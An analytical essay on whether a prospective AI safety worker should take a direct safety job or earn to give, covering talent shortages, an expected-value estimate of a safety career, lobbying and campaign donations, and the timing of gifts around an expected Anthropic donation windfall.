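*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) is the most useful overview of shortages. It draws on about three years of posts and some interviews. Its author had been involved in AI safety for only four months and warned that much of the material came from Coefficient Giving's grantmakers and from MATS, the research training programme formerly known as SERI MATS.

| Role | Evidence of a shortage |
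|---|---|
| Junior researchers | Little. Training programmes turn away nearly all applicants. |
| Senior researchers | Interviewed employers struggle to find people who can work independently and mentor others. |
| Research managers | Particularly hard to find, though they need not be outstanding researchers. |
| Policy staff | Little recent public evidence. Unpublished data points to a need for experienced political operators and people with both technical and policy knowledge. |
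| Security specialists | Nearly half of AI companies' vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board asked for security skills. Few programmes teach them for AI safety. |
| Operations staff | Many posts attract hundreds of applicants but few suitable ones. Experienced heads of operations are scarcest. |
| Founders | Anecdotes only. |

There appears to be a surplus of junior researchers. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. MATS admits 4 to 7 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent in summer 2023. Even so, between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows were due to complete such programmes in 2026. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its earlier alumni went on to work in AI safety. If 80 per cent of 2,000 new fellows did the same, the field would need 1,600 more posts, which is more than Abramovitch's estimate of its entire existing workforce. Some people attend more than one programme, and the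 field may be larger than he thought, but many fellows will probably not find a job in it soon.

A field with more junior researchers needs more senior ones to mentor them, and an employer without enough mentors will prefer candidates who need no supervision.

Training does little to correct the imbalance. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2,000 fellows in research in 2026 and only 300 in other kinds of work. It also reports that one round of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's fellowship drew thousands of applications, while a job helping to run it drew only a few qualified applicants. Research usually pays better and brings more recognition, so people who could do either have reason to choose research.

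The evidence for a shortage of founders is weaker than the attention to it suggests. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence that the field has too few, and suggested that potential founders might instead lack support. Funders nevertheless act as if founders were scarce. Coefficient Giving has recruited people to headhunt founders and in 2026 launched Project Tailwind to find and fund more. Muehlhauser listed dozens of projects that he thought needed a founder, including a trustworthy scorecard for AI companies. Such a list shows what funders want, but not how many capable people would take on the work if asked.

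### Applicants who are turned away

Muehlhauser wrote in a post that Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline because it had too few applications. Some commenters felt misled when over 1,500 people turned out to have applied. Alexander said he no longer urged suitable friends to apply when organisations made appeals like this one.

Muehlhauser said that his team had hired several people straight from university who soon moved a lot of money, but that it could take on only a limited number before it needed more experienced managers. One commenter asked why Coefficient Giving did not simply hire the runner-up. Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes did, but that often too few applicants met its standard and that managers had little time to spare.

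This is hard to reconcile with the largest claims about the job's value. In the middle case, someone half as effective as a typical grantmaker would still add $750,000 a year, three times the assumed cost of employing her. Coefficient Giving may set its standard too high, a weaker grantmaker may waste more of managers' time or make worse grants than this calculation allows, or an extra grantmaker may add much less than one would infer from the $30 million. Hazell conceded that Coefficient Giving had probably erred by hiring too slowly.

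Selection errors probably also exclude some good people. Even the best ways to assess candidates predict job performance only moderately well, and programmes with thousands of applicants can spend little time on each. Many fellowships have accepted fewer people than they had room for. Employers may see this as proof of a shortage, but it could also mean that the fellowships reject people who would have done well.

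Nearly all the evidence comes from organisations that are recruiting or from groups they fund. 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, wrote its grantmaking profile after several funders told it they were worried about finding staff. Coefficient Giving's actions give some support to its claim of a shortage. It planned to hire about 70 people across all its work in 2026, and its chief executive was considering higher pay because some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies. But this is evidence of a shortage of people who can do a few demanding jobs, not of a general shortage of people who want to work on AI safety.

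### A safety career priced in donations

An estimate from April 2026 seems to settle the choice in favour of direct work. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, calculated that an early-career safety researcher does as much good as someone donating $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania who was also considering earning to give as an entrepreneur, combined these assumptions:

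- AI has a 0.75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.
- Each doubling of the total amount of safety research reduces that risk by 5 per cent.
- The newcomer adds 1.7 years of research, adjusted for inexperience, to a total of about 15,000.
- Without her, 30 per cent of her contribution would not happen.
- About 90 billion lives are at stake, including future generations.
- A $4,000 donation to GiveWell's charities saves one life.

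Adding 1.7 years to 15,000 increases the total by about 0.011 per cent. At 5 per cent per doubling, this reduces the risk by about 0.0008 per cent of its size, so the lives saved are:

0.0075 × 0.0000082 × 90 billion × 0.3 ≈ 1,660

Saving these lives through donations would cost about $6.6 million, at $4,000 each. Hazem's calculator gives $13.6 million for the career, perhaps because it assigns the newcomer an average share of the field's progress. The yearly figure of $5.1 million is based on a career of only 3.6 years before AI transforms the world. It also accounts for GiveWell donations doing less good if AI soon ends poverty or causes a catastrophe.

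The answer depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to about $2.5 million a year if the risk is 0.38 per cent, the typical estimate of a group of forecasters with strong records. Hazem says it falls further, to $1 million, if doubling research reduces the risk by only 3 per cent instead of 5, although scaling in proportion would give about $1.5 million. Nobody has measured the effect of doubling research, and Hazem took the 5 per cent figure from a suggestion in a forum comment.

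In May, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that Hazem had wrongly attributed the 0.75 per cent risk to the group. Its actual 2022 estimate was 25 per cent, which would raise the answer to about $170 million a year. Hazem added a correction, warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

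Even with perfect inputs, someone worried about AI could not use the calculation to choose between working and donating, because it compares safety research with donations to global health, and she could donate to AI safety instead. If $200,000 would pay for an equally good researcher who would not otherwise work on safety, donating that amount does as much good as her own year of research, whether that year is worth a $1 million or a $170 million donation to GiveWell's charities. McAleese at first read the post as a reason to do research rather than fund it, but acknowledged the mistake when another commenter pointed it out.

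The model also assumes that safety research helps. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that the hard part was making sure one's effect was positive, since weak research can distract people or encourage false hope. If research has a 10 per cent chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise do good, its expected value falls by a fifth, and at 50 per cent it falls to zero.

### What advisers now recommend

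80,000 Hours now ranks helping others work on AI safety above much of the work itself. In 2026, its *Top career paths* listed fieldbuilding and grantmaking first and labelled both a "key bottleneck". It also listed founding new organisations as a top path, but in a more general group that included earning to give.

Bergal went further. She thought that many people whom large safety organisations were only just willing to hire could found or help start fieldbuilding organisations, and would do more good that way. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed that people able to do this should strongly consider it, but did not know how many there were.

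Bergal's main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Sixty per cent said that a programme or organisation her team funded was one of the four biggest influences on their careers. Bergal acknowledges that her team found some respondents through these same organisations, and that respondents may have thought of Coefficient Giving's grantees because it was asking the questions. The survey also missed people who encountered the same programmes but did not join the field.

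80,000 Hours gives the example of BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. Nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people it has reached now work full-time in the field. If BlueDot made each of those people about 10 per cent more likely to join, its team of seven would be responsible for nearly 100 careers. The 10 per cent is only an assumption, and someone who takes a post that another good applicant would have filled adds less than a whole career to the field. More introductory courses would mostly add to the number of junior candidates waiting for jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* recommends programmes for experienced people and for jobs that employers cannot fill.

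The management, recruitment or investing experience of someone already earning to give may now be worth more to the field than their donations. A recent graduate who wants to do research faces much stronger competition. 80,000 Hours advises people interested in grantmaking to apply for any advertised job that seems to fit them. It suggests that those who do not yet know enough about AI safety start in another role in the field, and recommends practising by informally assessing organisations or projects. People can also test their judgement through part-time grantmaking without giving up a salary. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary assessors, and Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* describes a programme that gives experts between $50,000 and $400,000 each to distribute.

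## What an individual donor can still add

The hypothetical programmer's extra $78,000 a year would have added about 0.05 per cent to Coefficient Giving's published AI safety grants for 2024, but would add less than 0.01 per cent to the $1 billion or more that the funder expected to commit in 2026. If she backs the same projects as the large funders, her money matters far less than it did two years ago. The best current case for earning to give is that she can pay for work those funders avoid.

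### Lobbying

American law makes lobbying hard for large funders to support. Donations to charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code are tax-deductible, but these charities may do only limited lobbying and cannot support candidates. Groups under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit, but donations to them are not deductible. A 2026 forum post, *stop donating to AI safety research*, argues that individuals should fund these groups because most private foundations and donor-advised funds cannot give them much. Coefficient Giving could, but the post says the organization worries about its reputation.

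According to the post, the AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the largest AI safety group of the second kind spent $310,000. This compares a whole industry with one group, and much of the industry's lobbying presumably had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The post also found only three policy grants among 158 AI grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2025, but a commenter named five more it had missed, each above $1 million. All five appear to have gone to charities, so the shortage is probably in lobbying rather than in policy work generally.

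A gift to a lobbying group costs the donor more because it is not deductible. Suppose the programmer earns $300,000, donates $90,000 and would pay 32 per cent tax on the donated income. Since 2026, donors cannot deduct the first 0.5 per cent of their income that they give away, which is $1,500 for her. A charitable gift therefore saves her 32 per cent of $88,500 in tax, or about $28,300, and costs her $61,700. She could instead give that $61,700 to a lobbying group, which would have to do about 46 per cent more good per dollar than the charity to be the better choice.

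Kaufman and Wise planned to give about $50,000 in 2025 to the AI Policy Network, which lobbies Congress for AI safety laws. Some groups don't want gifts that small. For example, ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI, accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more.

### Michael Dickens's $40,000

Michael Dickens researches where to donate and has published his reasoning for several years. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Dickens (2024) divided work on AI risk into technical research and policy. He favoured policy, including public advocacy, because he thought it much more neglected. By late 2025 he put the chance that AI destroys humanity at around 50 per cent and wanted a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone could prove it safe. He called this a bad plan, but less bad than any other he had heard.

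He looked for a grantmaker to give through and found none he trusted enough. Most of his charitable money was in a donor-advised fund, which ruled out political groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered to match donations to two of the charities he liked: up to $1.3 million for MIRI, and up to $900,000 for Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers. No grantmaker supported PauseAI US, another charity he liked, which organised protests and letter-writing campaigns to Congress. He thought nobody else was running such campaigns, and he planned to give PauseAI US $40,000.

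His gift was therefore very unlikely to replace a large funder's. But funders may avoid a group for good reasons. One commenter on *Where I Am Donating in 2024* argued that donations to PauseAI US do more harm than good, accusing it of deception among other things. If several funders consider a group and only one gives, that funder probably has the most favourable opinion of it, which may be too favourable.

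Dickens looked for evidence against his choice. He reviewed research on protests and found fairly good evidence that peaceful nationwide protests work, but no good evidence on small ones like PauseAI's. He also treated the lack of visible results from PauseAI's protests over the previous year as weak evidence against them. A donor who follows his method has to do this research herself, because no large funder has done it.

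### Capped gifts to candidates

One person can give a candidate for Congress at most $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for the primary and general elections together, so a billionaire can give a campaign no more than a programmer can. In October 2025, two days after asking readers to support Alex Bores, Neyman (2025) made the same case for Scott Wiener in *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*. Wiener had led the effort to pass California's AI safety law, and Bores was the main author of New York's. Kaufman and Wise gave each candidate $14,000, the most a couple can give.

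Employees of Anthropic did the same in larger numbers. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from them, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026. Transformer later counted $263,000 in donations from Anthropic staff to Bores, which would take at least 38 people even if each gave the maximum.

A campaign can spend an individual's direct contribution on whatever it needs most, including staff and rallies. Super PACs can accept gifts of any size, but they cannot legally coordinate their advertising with the candidate. Company money can come with further restrictions. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, Public First Action cannot use Anthropic's money for advertisements that support or oppose candidates.

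However, Bores lost his primary to Micah Lasher. One defeat doesn't show that the gifts were wasted. Rival super PACs each spent millions on the race, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, so the cap on direct gifts does not keep large donors out of an election.

The cap also makes these gifts a weak reason to choose a career for its pay. The programmer would already donate $12,000 from the safety organisation's salary, enough to give one candidate the full $7,000 and a second most of it. Her extra $78,000 from the software job would cover 11 more candidates, but she may not find 11 whose views on AI she wants to support. Campaigns gain most from having more donors, and people in direct work can be among them.

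### Unknown people and independent money

*We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 post by someone who works on AI safety communications and policy, argues that large funders are better at expanding proven organisations than at starting new ones. "Unhobbled" donors are willing to give quickly, without a tax deduction or a large institution's approval. If they pay for a new group's first year, the post argues, a large funder may later pay for its growth, so a small early gift can determine which organisations exist.

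Dickens gave $10,000 to the AI Safety and Governance Fund, a small group that tests which messages about AI risk persuade people, because he thought it could run many tests for little money. *My 2025 donations (so far)* (2025) describes about $460,000 in gifts, $360,000 of it the donor's own money, made after he sold some of his OpenAI shares. He first thought of himself as giving on behalf of the AI safety community, but then decided to back things he was unusually excited about. One gift supported a person whose plans he was not sure would succeed.

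Finding such people takes the same judgement that large funders struggle to hire for. A programmer with a full-time job may have only a few evenings a month to look. She is most likely to do better than a professional grantmaker when she already knows the person's work, for instance because they were colleagues.

A donation can also be valuable because it comes from outside the AI industry. *We need unhobbled donors* gives the example of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation. A software engineer at an unrelated company can give to METR without creating a conflict of interest.

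Small gifts do less to free an organisation from a dominant funder. Kaufman and Wise planned to give about $10,000 in 2025 to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, but that sum cannot end Transformer's reliance on Coefficient Giving. To raise a hypothetical $2 million a year from independent donors, an organisation would need 26 people giving $78,000 each.

### When one gift replaces another

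If a large funder would have paid for a project anyway, a small donor's gift mainly saves the funder money. Its value then depends on what the funder does with the savings:

value of the gift = gift × [(1 − p) + p × m]

Here p is the chance that the large funder would otherwise have paid, and m is the good done by each dollar the funder saves, compared with a dollar spent on the project. The table uses invented figures for a gift of $78,000.

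| Project | p | m | Value of the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, and the funder spends its savings fairly well | 80% | 0.5 | $46,800 |
| Popular, and the savings sit unspent | 80% | 0 | $15,600 |
| One that large funders avoid | 10% | 0.5 | $74,100 |

If the programmer's donation-equivalent of $70,000 is measured in dollars that nobody else would have supplied, earning to give is better only in the last case, by about $4,000. This assumes that the avoided project does as much good per dollar as the popular ones. If it does 10 per cent less, the gift is worth about $67,000 and direct work is better.

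New money can also fund projects that would otherwise rely on small donors. When Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell in July 2026, both organisations lowered the standard a project must meet for funding, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*. Projects that had just missed the old standard then had less need for small donors. That case concerns global health, but a large increase in AI safety funding could have the same effect.

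Suppose, for illustration, that the good an extra dollar does is inversely proportional to the field's total budget. If the budget triples, the programmer's $78,000 does as much good as $26,000 did before. She can avoid some of this loss by funding groups that the new donors won't fund, such as PauseAI US, but she then depends more on her own judgement of those groups.

### Kaufman's case for giving sooner

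Donations are expected to be worth less once the new money arrives, which is a reason to give before then. Kaufman (2025) made this argument in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* on 3 December 2025, when a prediction market's median date for Anthropic's stock market listing was June 2027. He imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from other donors that year and $10 million the next. A donor with $200,000 could give it all at once or half in each year. The second $100,000 would increase the charity's budget by 9 per cent if she gave it immediately, but by only 1 per cent if she waited.

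Kaufman stressed that organisations take time to grow. A charity that has already hired and trained staff can make better use of $10 million than one that has to start hiring when the money arrives. He also regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

The replies to Kaufman raised several doubts:

- Michael Dickens guessed that Anthropic had a 30 per cent chance of listing by the end of 2028, a 20 per cent chance of listing later and a 50 per cent chance of never doing so.
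- Nick Laing expected many employees to keep money they had meant to give, because few people under 40 give away millions after a windfall.
- David Manheim pointed out that the money would favour some work over others. He expected more of it for research on how AI models work internally, but probably none for PauseAI.
- Vasco Grilo thought large funders should already have shifted their spending towards the years when money does most good, leaving little advantage in giving early.

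The first three doubts matter less than they seem to, because giving early costs little if the money never comes. Suppose the charity's yearly output rises with the logarithm of its budget, so that each doubling adds the same amount. If the $10 million arrives, giving the whole $200,000 at once instead of splitting it gains:

ln(1.2 / 1.1) − ln(10.1 / 10) ≈ 0.077

If other donors give only $1 million again in the second year, giving early loses:

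2 × ln(1.1) − ln(1.2) ≈ 0.008

The possible gain is about nine times the possible loss, so giving early is better if the chance of the money arriving is more than about 10 per cent. The calculation leaves out investment returns, which would favour waiting if they were high. It also assumes that the money, if it arrives, will reach this particular charity. For a group that Anthropic's employees will never support, the chance may be below 10 per cent, and an even split would then be slightly better.

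Grilo's objection is harder to dismiss. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, increased its total giving by over 50 per cent in 2025. But it had admitted to spending too slowly on AI safety in 2024, so a donor could not assume it had found the right pace.

Anthropic went public in November 2026, seven months before the market's median date and at about five times the $300 billion valuation that Kaufman mentioned. The donations are taking longer because of limits on selling shares, although KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that at least one founder planned to donate within weeks. People who gave early in 2025 therefore had more than a year when donations like theirs were relatively scarce. Nobody yet knows how much of the new money will go to AI safety.

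Kaufman followed his own advice in 2025 and, as he reports in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, drew $72,000 from savings to give more. This raised his and Wise's donations to 81 per cent of their income, from about half since 2014. The coming donations were one reason, but he considered it more important that AI might transform the world very soon. By 2026 the couple were prioritising political donations.

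Kaufman's argument applies much more to people who already have savings than to people choosing a career. If the programmer starts at the software company in January 2027, Anthropic's employees may be free to donate before she has given half of her first year's $90,000. Most of her gifts over a ten-year career would come after the period he thought so valuable.

### Whom 80,000 Hours advises to consider it

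80,000 Hours recommends that many people at least consider earning to give, though it does not think this is typically the best way to have an impact. The clearest candidates are people who are a good fit for well-paid work that does no harm and who know of no direct job that would suit them as well. It also suggests earning to give to people who are already doing well in such a job and do not want to leave, and to those who want to build skills there for direct work later.

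In 2015, Todd also recommended earning to give to people who are very unsure which problem is most pressing. But if they save their money until they decide, they may miss the period when Kaufman thinks it would do the most good. 80,000 Hours also recommends earning to give to people who want to help an area where money is scarcer than staff. Lobbying for AI safety may be one such area, but technical research backed by a large funder probably is not.

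80,000 Hours suggests using earning to give as a baseline. A reader estimates how much she could donate from the best-paid harmless job she would do well in, then looks for direct work that would do more good. The programmer already has an offer from a safety organisation to compare with that baseline. A colleague on the same salary who has applied for 20 safety jobs without an offer can start donating from her next pay cheque while she keeps applying.
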